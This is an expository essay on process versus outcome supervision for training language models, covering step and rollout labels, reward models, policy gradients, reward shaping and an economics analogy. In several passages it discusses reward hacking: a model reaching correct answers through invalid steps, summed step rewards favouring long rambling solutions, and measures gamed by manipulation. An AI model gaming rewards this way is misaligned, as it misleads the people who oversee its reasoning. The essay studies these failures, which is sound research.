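# Whether step labels carry information beyond what outcomes determine

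## Outcome labels, step labels and where they come from

Language models usually solve problems by writing out their working step by step before stating an answer. Developers who want to improve a model can use outcome supervision, which marks only the final answer as right or wrong, or process supervision, which marks each step. Researchers have compared the two mostly on mathematics, where a computer can instantly check an answer against a key, but a person or a model has to read the working. The distinction had circulated in blog posts before *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) tested it thoroughly in experiments at DeepMind. One of the paper's examples shows why the distinction matters.

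### One solution, marked twice

Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out. He goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every 2 days?

The model's first step correctly multiplies three outings by two masks to get 6 masks a day. The next step includes the claims that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplies 6 by 2 to get 12, which is the correct final answer.

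An outcome label is a judgment of the final result only, and here it is positive because 12 matches the reference answer. A step label is a judgment of one step of a solution, and a person reading these steps would mark the first correct and the second incorrect. Uesato and colleagues asked their annotators to find the first step with a "major mistake". They then labelled every earlier step correct, and that step and every later one incorrect. Under this rule, the last line of the face-mask solution, the number 12, gets both a negative step label and a positive outcome label.

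Researchers often call such a solution, which reaches the right answer by wrong steps, a false positive. Uesato and colleagues chose this example because it was bad, so it doesn't show how often false positives occur. The model that produced it had learned only from whether its final answers were right, and that training gave it no reason to count the days correctly.

### Policies, rewards and reward models

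Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates it with a thermostat that has to keep a room near 70°F and starts by switching the heater on and off at random. At each moment, the thermostat reads the temperature and picks an action, on or off. It receives a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that turns a temperature into an action. Training adjusts this rule so that rewarded actions become more common, and after many rounds the thermostat turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

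For a model that solves problems in steps, the policy is the model itself, treated as a rule for choosing the next step given the problem and the steps so far. The solution is the whole written sequence, including the final answer. The policy assigns probabilities to possible next steps and draws one, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The success probability of a step under a given policy is the chance that the policy, continuing from that step, reaches a correct final answer. If a correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and nothing else earns any reward, this probability equals the policy's expected future reward from that step, which is called the step's value in reinforcement learning.

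At every update, the training algorithms that Lambert describes combine the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make an action more likely with a number for how good the action was. The action becomes more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative. Outcome labels and step labels set that number differently. In the simplest outcome-based methods, every part of a solution receives the same number, so the claim about two days in a day gets as much credit as the correct multiplication before it.

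Fresh labels can be slow or expensive to collect, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. An outcome reward model learns from outcome labels to score solutions, and a process reward model learns from step labels to score each step. However, a model can score each step even if nobody judged the steps. Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model also produces a score after every step, but it learns to predict whether the finished solution had the right answer, while their process reward model learns to predict whether the steps so far are correct.

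A reward model can be used without changing the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), the source of the grade-school problems that include the face-mask example, used an early form of this with a scorer that had learned only from final answers. A process reward model gives a score for each step, so the step scores must be combined into one score per solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) multiplies them, while *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes the lowest. The choice can change which solution wins. By multiplication, a solution with ten steps at 0.95 each scores about 0.60 and loses to one with two steps at 0.90 each, which scores 0.81. Under the lowest-score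 rule, the ten-step solution wins by 0.95 to 0.90.

### People who read the steps

The best-documented human step labels are in PRM800K, a dataset that OpenAI released with Lightman and colleagues' paper. It has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A language model wrote the solutions, and the problems come from MATH, which is considerably harder than grade-school arithmetic.

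Labellers rated each step positive, neutral or negative. The written instructions define a neutral step as one that is appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contains only computations that a reader can easily verify. A positive step meets the same criteria and also makes progress towards the solution. Any other step is negative. In one entry, about the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000, the opening step only restates the aim and is rated neutral. A later step is rated negative because it factors 200,000 as 2⁹ × 5⁴, which equals 320,000. For nearly all of the dataset, labellers stopped at the first negative step.

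These ratings cover more than whether a step is true. A correct computation counts as negative if it is too tangled to check easily, and the line between neutral and positive depends on whether the step makes progress. Uesato and colleagues' instructions also mix truth with progress, defining a "major mistake" as either a step that expresses incorrect information or one that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Annotators have to look ahead to apply the second criterion.

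The information labellers are given also matters. Uesato and colleagues gave annotators the problem, the model's solution and a complete reference solution. Lightman and colleagues gave theirs the correct final answer but no reference solution, because they worried that a worked solution would bias labellers towards one path. They thought the answer alone could help labellers correct their own misunderstandings. Both groups could therefore tell whether the model's final answer was correct.

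The outcome also shaped which solutions the PRM800K labellers read. The researchers mostly showed them "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which their best process reward model at the time rated highly despite a wrong final answer. Only about 14% of the labelled solutions end correctly. A labeller who has the right answer and sees that a solution misses it knows there is an error to find. This is a sensible way to spend an annotation budget, but it means the researchers mostly weren't looking for solutions like the face-mask one, which has a right answer and a wrong step.

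### Rollouts checked against a known answer

Human labels at this scale are expensive, and much of the work since has tried to produce step labels without people. *FreePRM* (2025) divides the automatic methods into those that infer a step's correctness from final outcomes and those that have a model read and criticise the step.

Math-Shepherd, by Wang and colleagues, is the standard method for inferring step labels from outcomes. It defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To measure this, Wang and colleagues take a solution to a problem with a known answer, cut the solution off after the step in question, and have a model called the completer finish it several times, eight in their setup. A program compares the final answers with the known one. Each continuation is a rollout, and the resulting label is a rollout label. Many papers call the method Monte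 Carlo estimation, which is the general term for estimating a probability by repeated sampling.

The eight results can become a label in two ways. The soft label is the fraction of rollouts that end correctly, so three successes in eight give 0.375. The hard label is 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 if none does. A step from which the completer succeeds only one time in ten still gets a hard label of 1 about 57% of the time, because the chance of eight straight failures is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The soft label directly estimates the completer's success probability, but the completer may not be the model that wrote the solution or the model that will later train on the labels.

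No one reads the step, so its content affects the label only through what the completer does next. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes such labels as "anchored to the final target". In the face-mask solution, the bad step ends with the number 12. A competent completer continuing from there would most likely copy the 12 into its final answer all eight times, and the step would receive a perfect score.

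### Models and proof checkers as judges

The other automatic method uses a large language model as the judge instead of a human reader. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, asked a model to go through each solution paragraph by paragraph, decide whether each paragraph was logically and mathematically valid, and stop at the first error. The instructions concern step validity, meaning whether a step is true and follows from the problem and the earlier steps, regardless of where it leads. The prompt contains the problem and the entire solution, including its final answer, but no reference answer, so the judge has to rely on whatever mathematics it can do itself.

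Other judges are given a reference solution. *ExpRL* (2026) prompts its judge to extract between two and six checkpoints from that solution and then score each step from 1 to 5. A step gets the top score if it directly advances the reference path and the bottom score if it is misleading or contradicts that path. Because this label compares the step with one particular way of solving the problem, a valid step on a different route could score badly. Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions from their labellers to avoid a similar bias.

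A proof checker applies a much stricter standard. Lean, the most commonly used checker in this work, verifies proofs written in a formal language. A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, turn Lean's error reports into step labels. A tactic that raises no error satisfies Lean's logical rules and counts as locally sound, even if it doesn't help finish the proof. Lean can check this from the theorem, the tactics so far and its rules, without predicting how the rest of the proof will go.

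The rewards that Kim and Yun build from these reports do depend on the outcome. If the whole proof passes, every tactic gets the full reward. If the proof fails, the tactics before the first error get one reward, and the failing tactic and all those after it get another. A useless but harmless tactic can therefore get different rewards depending on how the rest of the proof turned out.

Lean cannot check ordinary prose, which is how most mathematics is written. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) therefore have a model write each step of a proof twice, as a sentence and as Lean code. Lean checks the code, and the sentence gets the same label. The model writes everything in one pass without access to Lean's output, since otherwise it would repair the mistakes that the researchers want to label. Code can also fail for reasons unrelated to the mathematics, such as bad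 syntax, so another model call uses the error message to try to tell a faulty argument from faulty code. A sentence's label therefore depends on Lean's exact check of the matching code and, when that code fails, on a model's judgement of why it failed.

The Math-Shepherd recipe also cannot be applied to LeanPRM, because a proof of an inequality has no final answer for a program to check. Whether the proof is correct depends only on whether each step follows from the ones before.

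### What a step label could add

Someone with the answer key, the completer and enough computing time could reproduce every Math-Shepherd label, apart from sampling variation, without understanding the solutions. It is far less clear that they could reproduce an annotator's verdict on "there are 2 days in a day", because the key contains only the number 12. For any step label, whatever its source, the question is whether it carries information that someone who knew the outcome test could not have worked out.

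If step labels carry information beyond what outcomes determine, they can teach a model something that outcome labels can't. Otherwise, they can only help it learn the same thing faster. The question also matters for oversight, because OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) claims that the method trains a model to produce reasoning that is "endorsed by humans". That description fits labels from people who read and approve each step, but labels computed from the final answers of rollouts involve no human judgment of the step.

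## What it means for a step label to be determined by outcomes

A rollout label and an annotator's verdict differ in what someone would have to know to reproduce them. Some notation makes this exact. Let h be the problem together with the steps written so far, and let π be the policy. Let R be the outcome test, which gives 1 if a finished solution has the correct final answer and 0 if it doesn't. The success probability is then

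V(h) = E[R | h, π].

E means the expected value, or long-run average, and the vertical bar means "given". If π succeeds from h three-quarters of the time, V(h) is 0.75.

### Two kinds of label

A step label L is outcome-determined if anyone can compute it, without consulting another judge, by running the policy π from h, applying the test R to each ending and doing arithmetic on the results. Math-Shepherd's soft and hard labels are both outcome-determined, with the completer as the policy. So is a step's advantage, which in this setting is the success probability after the step minus the success probability before it. A label with sampling error still counts, because anyone can repeat the sampling.

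The text h is on the list only because the calculation resumes from it. Someone who reads h and objects to a step is acting as the further judge.

An independent label also depends on a standard S, meaning a rule about which steps are acceptable, that the outcome test does not contain. The formal condition is

I(L; S | h, R, π) > 0.

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much, on average, seeing L reduces uncertainty about S. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The condition requires that someone who already has the text, the whole outcome test and the policy would still learn something about the standard from the label. A label decided by a coin toss is unpredictable but fails this condition, because the toss is unrelated to any standard.

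The uncertainty a label reduces has to be about S rather than the step's validity. The wording of a mathematical step settles whether it is valid, and h contains the step. Once h is known, the mutual information between the label and the step's validity is therefore zero, however careful the annotator was. A reader of h can still be uncertain about what the people commissioning the labels will accept.

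Whether a label is independent therefore depends on what someone already knows. If a developer knows that the standard is strict step validity and can check validity perfectly, an annotator's labels add no information, because the developer could have written them.

### Two solutions that outcomes cannot separate

When the task is to find |x| given 2x + 10 = 0, one solution might correctly write x = −5, while another writes x = 5, which is false because 2 × 5 + 10 is 20. If the policy always takes the absolute value correctly in the next step, both solutions end at 5.

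The success probability after either step is 1, and the two steps have the same advantage because both solutions start from the same problem. Recording the final answers instead of marking them right or wrong wouldn't distinguish the steps either, because every rollout from either one ends in 5. So no calculation from outcomes can tell the steps apart, even though one is valid and the other isn't. If the task had asked for x, the same false step would have led to a wrong answer.

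Suppose a learner considers two standards equally likely. Under the lenient one, any step is acceptable if it leads to the right answer. Under the strict one, every step must be valid. The learner can identify the standard from a label on x = 5, because a lenient judge would approve the step and a strict judge would reject it. That label carries one bit of information, or about 0.53 bits if the annotator errs one time in ten. A label on x = −5 carries no information about the standard, since both judges would approve the step.

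A large set of labels can contain little information about the standard if most of them are on steps where the candidate standards agree. This may apply to PRM800K, which consists mostly of solutions with wrong answers. In those solutions, the false step often caused the wrong answer, so a lenient judge would also object to it.

### Credit, facts and norms

A learner can get three different things from a step label, and only one of them is information about what the designers want.

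Suppose a model multiplies correctly, then miscopies a number and gets the wrong answer. An outcome label counts equally against both steps. Rollout labels measure how often continuations from each step reach the correct answer. If they are 7/8 after the multiplication and 0 after the miscopying, the miscopying is the step to change. With enough attempts, the model could have learned which step was at fault from final answers alone.

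A label can also supply a fact that the learner could not compute. Suppose a step claims that 8,051 is prime, and the model is too weak to factor the number. The model learns from a negative label that the claim is false (8,051 is 83 × 97). The formula doesn't count this information, because it assumes that anyone who has h knows everything that follows from h, including the factors of 8,051. Real models don't, so a label that carries zero bits about the standard can still be very useful to them. If the step makes a claim about the world, such as the boiling point of a solvent, h doesn't determine whether it is true. The label is then informative even to a perfect reasoner, but the information is about the solvent, not about the standard.

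Finally, a label can express a norm about acceptable methods. PRM800K's instructions required labelers to mark a correct computation negative if it was too tangled to check easily. A model could not learn that rule by factoring better or running more rollouts. Credit and facts help a model meet a standard it already has, whereas a norm changes the standard. But a model can't tell from a negative label alone whether the step was false or just hard to read.

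*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) shows that training with rewards based only on outcomes can improve a model's ability to judge steps. Each model in the experiment reasoned about a written solution, judged every step and then predicted whether the solution's outcome was correct. The reward depended only on that prediction. After training on 3,200 solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5, although it was built on a different base model.

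This is strong evidence that a model can learn to find errors without step labels. But the researchers asked the model to judge whether each step was valid, so the outcome rewards made it better at applying a standard they had given it in words.

Fan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much information the model's reasoning must contain about the true step labels. The bound is the model's uncertainty about the outcome before it reasons, minus a penalty for errors in its final predictions, minus the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if the step labels were known. For example, if two outcomes start out equally likely (1 bit), the model is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the step labels leave 0.2 bits of uncertainty, the reasoning must contain at least 0.33 bits about the step labels. The bound weakens when invalid steps sometimes lead to right answers and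 sometimes to wrong ones, because the last term grows. On tasks where models use tools over several turns, the three models tested gained only 2.5 to 5.4 points, as one would expect if success there depends less closely on individual steps.

### What can be recovered from finite data

Computing a label from outcomes may be possible in principle but require more outcomes than anyone can collect. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) calculates how many are needed, using a model that applies to both factory lines and AI reasoning. In the model, a process runs through H stages and then passes or fails. Under outcome supervision, the learner observes everything that happened at each stage and the final result. Under process supervision, it also observes a label of 1 or 0 for the validity of each step, and under partial supervision it gets this label only every k steps. Emadi calls these labels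 "exogenous" and does not require the learner to know the rule that generates them.

In the tasks Emadi considers, the outcome is the product of the step labels, so a solution reaches the right answer only if every step is valid. The solution containing x = 5 violates this assumption because its step labels are 0 and 1, whose product is 0, but it passes the outcome test. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) explicitly avoids the assumption and uses the outcome label only to supervise the final state of a solution.

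Emadi's main theorem compares two hypotheses about step t: that it is valid and that it contains an error. All later steps work the same way under both. Immediately after step t, the hypotheses predict different distributions over the solution's mathematical content, and Δ² measures the difference. Later steps blur it. A sound solution may go wrong, a flawed one may recover, and different routes may arrive at the same place. If each step preserves at most a fraction η of the difference, no more than η^(H−t) × Δ² is left at the end. Telling the hypotheses apart from outcomes alone therefore requires at least

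n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) × Δ²)

independent outcomes. Here ε is the total error allowed, which is the false-alarm rate plus the miss rate, and the bound applies when the difference remaining at the end is small.

The number of outcomes needed grows exponentially with a step's distance from the result. With η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, a step 50 steps from the end needs about 1,900 outcomes, a step 100 from the end about 380,000, and a step 150 from the end about 73 million. These figures ignore the factor (1 − ε)², which matters little when ε is small. Emadi calls the greatest distance that a given amount of data can reach the critical horizon. For a million outcomes it is about 110 steps, and doubling the data adds fewer than seven. If η is 0.7, the horizon for a million outcomes falls to about 32 steps. Emadi also constructs a case in which a standard statistical test achieves the same exponential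 rate, so the bound can't be much improved in general. Sampling many endings from the same point extends the horizon only logarithmically.

The proof doesn't use the product assumption, so the theorem also covers cases like the |x| problem. Taking the absolute value turns −5 and 5 into the same number, so no amount of outcome data is enough to tell them apart. Many steps fall between that extreme and an error that is obvious from the answer. Their validity affects the outcome, but too weakly to detect in practice.

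Emadi's illustration for language models uses made-up probabilities in which a solution with a "fatal error" gets back on track one time in ten, but under the product assumption no solution can recover from an invalid step. Outcomes can still be uninformative under that assumption, because sound steps are often followed by mistakes. If 50 steps remain and each is valid with probability 0.95, a solution that is sound so far succeeds about 8% of the time, while one with an error never does. It would take nearly 40 failed continuations in a row to reject the hypothesis that a solution is sound so far at the usual 5% threshold.

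The experiments support the mathematics more than they support any particular horizon for AI. In artificial processes with a known η of 0.7 and 1,000 samples per hypothesis, a simple classifier's accuracy fell to chance about 23 steps from the outcome. The formula gives a limit of 26 steps. Emadi's language model experiments measured quantities other than η, so the figures of 110 and 32 steps are illustrations.

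Seemingly to the contrary, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from outcomes needs no more data than learning from step rewards, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. However, the paper defines the outcome as the sum of the step rewards. The outcome therefore omits only how that total is divided among the steps, and the model cannot represent a norm that the outcome ignores.

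Jia and colleagues' theorem also requires the training data to cover, reasonably often, every situation a candidate policy might reach and every action it might take there. This is hard to achieve for language models. They acknowledge that when each situation includes all the text so far, covering the last situation amounts to covering whole solutions. The number of possible solutions grows exponentially with length. Emadi cites exponentially poor coverage as the reason the two results don't conflict. Even with good coverage, the theorem guarantees only that the learned step rewards give each policy approximately the right average total, so individual step rewards can still be wrong if their errors cancel out.

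### An older answer from economics

Economists faced a similar question when they studied how to pay people whose work nobody can watch. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) models an employer (the "principal") who hires an agent. The agent privately chooses an action a, usually thought of as effort. Effort and luck together produce a payoff x, and the agent's pay depends on x. Suppose both parties can also observe another signal, y. Holmström asked when a contract based on x and y can make both better off than one based on x alone.

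The extra signal is worthless exactly when the joint probability of x and y, given a, splits into two factors:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × k(x, a).

The action a appears only in the second factor, and y appears only in the first. So once x is known, the probability of any value of y is the same whatever the agent did. Statisticians then call x a sufficient statistic for a. Under Holmström's informativeness principle, y is valuable if and only if x is not sufficient in this sense.

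One of Holmström's examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before breaking down. Some parts are outside the repairman's control, so knowing which part failed adds information about effort, and the best contract pays more when the failure wasn't the repairman's responsibility. By contrast, his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016), considers insurance where precautions make a break-in less likely but don't affect how much the burglar takes. Once a break-in has happened, the size of the loss adds no information about the precautions, so the insured should pay a fixed deductible and the insurer the rest.

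The analogy with step labels is close up to a point. The action corresponds to how the model reasons, the payoff to the result of the outcome test, and the extra signal to a step label. In the |x| problem, a correct final answer is not a sufficient statistic for the reasoning, because it leaves open whether the model wrote −5 or 5. Even an imperfect label can help, since Holmström shows that any informative signal, however noisy, has positive value if it costs nothing to obtain and use. However, Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2017) show in *The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints* that an informative signal may be worthless if the contract can't adjust pay in response, for example because pay is capped.

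However, the x in Holmström's principle is the result of one attempt, while the definition of an outcome-determined label allows unlimited retries. After a single failure, rollouts from the middle of the solution can show that the early steps were promising. That makes a rollout label informative in Holmström's sense even though it is outcome-determined. His agent's action is also hidden, whereas a developer can read every step the model writes but may lack a judgment of those steps.

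The signal is also valuable for a different reason. Holmström assumes that the agent dislikes risk and has to be compensated when pay depends on luck, and a better signal reduces that cost. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring the action brings no gain when the agent is indifferent to risk. Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, which corresponds to indifference to risk. Noisy rewards can slow training, but Holmström's model doesn't include training, so his theorem can't show that step labels help a model learn.

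Most importantly, Holmström's principal already knows the goal, which is the payoff, and uses the signal only to get more of it at lower cost, whereas an independent step label can change what the model is supposed to do. Another model in Holmström's lecture is a better comparison. In it, the agent divides effort between useful work, e₁, and manipulation, e₂, and the principal values only e₁ but pays according to e₁ + e₂. Stronger incentives produce more manipulation, even though luck plays no part and the measure is perfectly accurate. Holmström's real-world example is the bank Wells Fargo, where managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. If designers want valid reasoning, the step x = 5 is a small example of the same problem, because it gets full marks on the outcome test and would still get them if the outcome were measured more precisely.

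## When step rewards only reduce noise and when they change what is rewarded

A step label affects a policy only through the reward a developer builds from it, and how the developer builds that reward can matter as much as where the label came from. The reward can preserve the goal of training even if the labels come from human readers, or change it even if they are computed from outcomes.

### The same gradient with less noise

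Suppose the only reward is R, which is 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. The simplest training method estimates the following quantity, called the policy gradient, and moves the model's parameters in that direction:

g = E[ Σₜ R × ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ].

Here hₜ is the problem with the steps written so far, aₜ is the step the policy writes next, and the sum runs over all steps in the solution. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) is the direction that makes aₜ more likely. The same R multiplies the term for every step, good or bad. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the resulting mistakes average out, but often only over many attempts.

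Replacing R with the success probability after the step, V(hₜ₊₁), doesn't change g. Once hₜ and aₜ are fixed, the direction is fixed too, and only R still varies, depending on how the policy finishes the solution. V(hₜ₊₁) is by definition the average of R over those endings, so multiplying the direction by V(hₜ₊₁) gives the same average as multiplying it by R.

Subtracting V(hₜ), the success probability before the step, makes no difference to the average either. The probabilities of all possible next steps add up to 1, so the policy can only make one step more likely at the expense of others. Averaged over the steps the policy might choose, the directions cancel exactly:

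Σₐ π(a | h) ∇ log π(a | h) = Σₐ ∇π(a | h) = ∇1 = 0.

Any number that doesn't depend on aₜ therefore drops out, which leaves

g = E[ Σₜ (V(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ)) × ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ].

The gradient now weights each step by its advantage. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) list six weights that give the same expected gradient, and note that using the advantage gives the gradient estimate almost the lowest possible variance.

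If a step leads to a right answer 60% of the time, a single outcome has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The mean of eight rollouts has a variance of 0.24 / 8 = 0.03, and the exact success probability has none.

To calculate the effect on the gradient in a small case, suppose the policy chooses with equal probability between a step that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 20% of the time. A single parameter controls the choice, and the derivative of the chosen step's log-probability with respect to that parameter is +0.5 for the better step and −0.5 for the worse one.

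| Weight on the chosen step | Average gradient | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Exact success probability after the step | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Advantage estimated from eight rollouts before the step and eight after | 0.10 | 0.014 |
| Exact advantage | 0.10 | 0 |

With the exact advantage, a single attempt is enough. The better step has an advantage of 0.2 and the worse one −0.2, so the product with the direction is 0.10 either way. Rollouts take computing time, though, and the example doesn't settle whether they are worth it. The third row uses 16 rollouts, and 17 ordinary attempts would have reduced the variance further, to about 0.005.

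Step rewards that only reduce noise can still improve training. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) started from PPO, a standard training algorithm that uses a second network to predict success probabilities. It replaced those predictions with rollouts by the current policy and kept everything else the same, including a reward based only on final answers. With models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters trained on grade-school and competition mathematics, the new version outperformed both ordinary PPO and methods that give every step the same weight, and took up to three times less wall-clock time. PPO's network had been barely better than chance at ranking alternative next steps. Nobody judged any reasoning in this experiment, so the whole improvement came from better credit assignment.

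The policies trained with rollouts also did better on test problems than other policies with the same training accuracy. A less noisy gradient can evidently lead to a different policy, even though the goal is the same.

Rollouts help least on the hardest problems. *The Variance of Thought* (Li, 2026) shows that the number needed grows as 1/P when the success probability P is small. At P = 0.01, a label based on eight rollouts has a 92% chance of seeing all eight fail, in which case a step that leaves a slim chance of success gets the same label as one that leaves none.

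### Rollouts by a different model

The argument above requires the current policy's own success probabilities. Math-Shepherd's completer may be a different model, and even a copy of the policy goes out of date as training proceeds.

Suppose a problem has a clever solution by substitution and a laborious one by algebra. A strong completer succeeds 90% of the time after the first step of the substitution and 70% after the first step of the algebra. The policy succeeds only 20% of the time after the substitution step and 50% after the algebra step. If training weights the steps by the completer's success rates, it pushes the policy towards the substitution, and the policy's accuracy falls, at least until it learns to complete that solution. Schulman and colleagues consider this kind of bias worse than noise, because no amount of data removes it.

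The bias disappears if the weight on each step also includes the changes at all later steps. Let U(h) be the completer's success probability, and let the last change end at the actual result R. The changes from step t onwards then add up to

(U(hₜ₊₁) − U(hₜ)) + (U(hₜ₊₂) − U(hₜ₊₁)) + … + (R − U(h_last)) = R − U(hₜ).

The intermediate terms cancel. The remaining U(hₜ) doesn't depend on aₜ, so it drops out of the average as before. Jia and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the best policy. No matter which policy's advantages are used as step rewards, the policy with the highest total reward is also best by the original outcome test.

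*Rewarding Progress* (2024) recommends rewarding steps by their advantages under a separate "prover" policy, because this can help the trained policy explore. Outcomes still determine these labels, but the labels depend on what both the prover and the policy being trained can do.

### Adding up scores instead of changes in scores

The same cancellation is behind a much older theorem from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). A developer can reward each step with the change in any function Φ of the situation, called a potential, without altering which policy is best. No other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the developer knows more about the task. When solutions have a finite length, Φ must also be zero at the end, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points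 out. The extra rewards then add up to −Φ(problem), which is the same for every solution to that problem.

The theorem applies even if Φ is a human judgment of the reasoning. In the earlier problem of finding |x| given 2x + 10 = 0, x = −5 is valid and x = 5 is not, but both lead to the right answer. Let Φ be 1 while every step so far is valid, 0 after an invalid step, and 0 at the end. The valid solution gets −1 at the end and the invalid one gets −1 at x = 5, so both have the same total. The labels are independent under the mutual-information definition, but the reward built from them can only affect how quickly the policy learns.

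Training rarely meets the theorem's conditions exactly. *TACO* (2026), a method for models that use tools, tests whether the model can answer correctly before and after a tool call and uses the difference as the call's reward. This reward has the form of a change in potential, but the test only approximates the success probability, and the algorithm then rescales rewards within each group of solutions. *TACO* therefore presents the theorem as support for the design and claims no guarantee for the whole system.

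Adding up the scores themselves departs further from rewarding outcomes alone. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Save the Good Prefix* that most existing methods add up a process reward model's scores in this way. A three-step solution that scores 0.9 at each step and ends correctly then earns 3.7, including 1 for the answer, while a rambling ten-step solution that scores 0.5 at each step and ends incorrectly earns 5. These scores could be perfectly accurate probabilities of success. Jia and colleagues construct a case in which rewarding such probabilities selects a policy at least a third of a point worse than the best, where total reward runs from 0 to 1.

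Reinforcement learning researchers encountered this problem long before language models. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe an agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998 with a reward for progress towards a goal. It learned to drive in circles because it gained reward while approaching the goal and lost none while moving away. If the reward had been based on changes in distance in both directions, the gains and losses over each lap would have cancelled out.

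Averaging the step scores removes the direct reward for extra steps, but solutions can still grow. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) rewarded a small model for the proportion of its steps that matched a reference solution and penalised solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. On 45 test questions, its solutions still differed in length from the reference by about 6.5 steps, compared with 3.6 for a model trained only on final answers. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a bonus that a solution can earn only once can change which solutions the reward favours.

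*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, acknowledges that these methods "sometimes implicitly redefine the reward function". This can happen without any new information about what people want. For example, a developer who sums success probabilities accidentally changes the goal using only the outcome test and arithmetic.

### When rewarding validity reverses a ranking

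Rewarding validity directly is a deliberate change to the goal. Suppose a developer has to choose between two policies. Policy A gives the right answer 90% of the time, but only 50% of its solutions are valid throughout. Policy B gives the right answer 85% of the time, and 95% of its solutions are valid throughout. B's validity can exceed its accuracy because 10% of its solutions make no mistakes but stop before reaching an answer.

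An outcome reward favours A. If the reward is accuracy plus λ times validity, the totals are

A: 0.90 + 0.50λ

B: 0.85 + 0.95λ.

B scores higher than A when 0.45λ is greater than 0.05, or when λ is above about 0.11. At λ = 0.1, A is still slightly ahead, 0.950 to 0.945. At λ = 0.2, B leads 1.04 to 1.00. In general, the threshold is the accuracy lost divided by the validity gained. Palandye and colleagues instead weight the step reward by λ and the outcome reward by 1 − λ, which would make the threshold exactly 0.10.

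More outcome data would not produce this reversal, because it would only confirm that A is more accurate. Someone has to decide that 45 points of validity are worth giving up five points of accuracy, and λ expresses that decision. The trade-off would suit a developer whose users rely on the working, but not one who only needs the answers.

If every policy with the highest possible accuracy already writes only valid solutions, adding a reward for validity can't change which policies are best. Those policies already maximize both terms, and any other policy has lower accuracy and no higher validity. Complete Lean proofs are close to this case. Lean accepts a proof only if every tactic in it is sound, so a policy that always produces accepted proofs already has perfect accuracy and validity. In the |x| problem, by contrast, one policy could always write −5 and another always 5, and both would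 have perfect accuracy. Any positive λ then favours the valid policy without reducing accuracy.

This reasoning applies to the best available policies, and a model in training usually isn't one of them. Even on a task where the most accurate policy would be valid, a reward for validity can favour B over A during training.

Jia and colleagues assume that step rewards sum to the outcome reward. This rules out such a reversal, because under a norm against writing x = 5, two solutions with the same outcome would have different total rewards.

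### Rewards that count validity only when the answer is right

Developers who want to reward good steps often worry that a policy will collect points for plausible working and neglect the answer. One remedy is a gate, which cancels the step reward whenever the final answer is wrong. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, use one to train models that answer questions about images. Leaving out a small bonus for consistency between the last step and the stated answer, their reward is

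0.10 × format + 0.25 × right + 0.75 × right × match.

"Format" and "right" are each 0 or 1, and "match" is the proportion of steps whose results agree, in order, with those of a reference solution. A well-formatted solution with a wrong answer gets 0.10 however good its steps are. One with a right answer gets 0.35 if no steps match and 1.10 if they all do, so a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one.

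Between two solutions to the same problem, a gate puts accuracy first and uses validity only to break ties, but this doesn't hold between two policies. Suppose all of A's valid solutions have right answers. Then 50% of A's solutions are both right and valid, compared with 85% of B's. If the gated reward is accuracy plus λ times the proportion that are both, A gets 0.90 + 0.50λ and B gets 0.85 + 0.85λ, so B scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.14. The threshold is 0.11 without the gate, which raises it by giving no reward for B's unfinished solutions. StructReward's weights of 0.25 and 0.75 correspond to a λ of 3, so B would score well above A if "match" measured validity.

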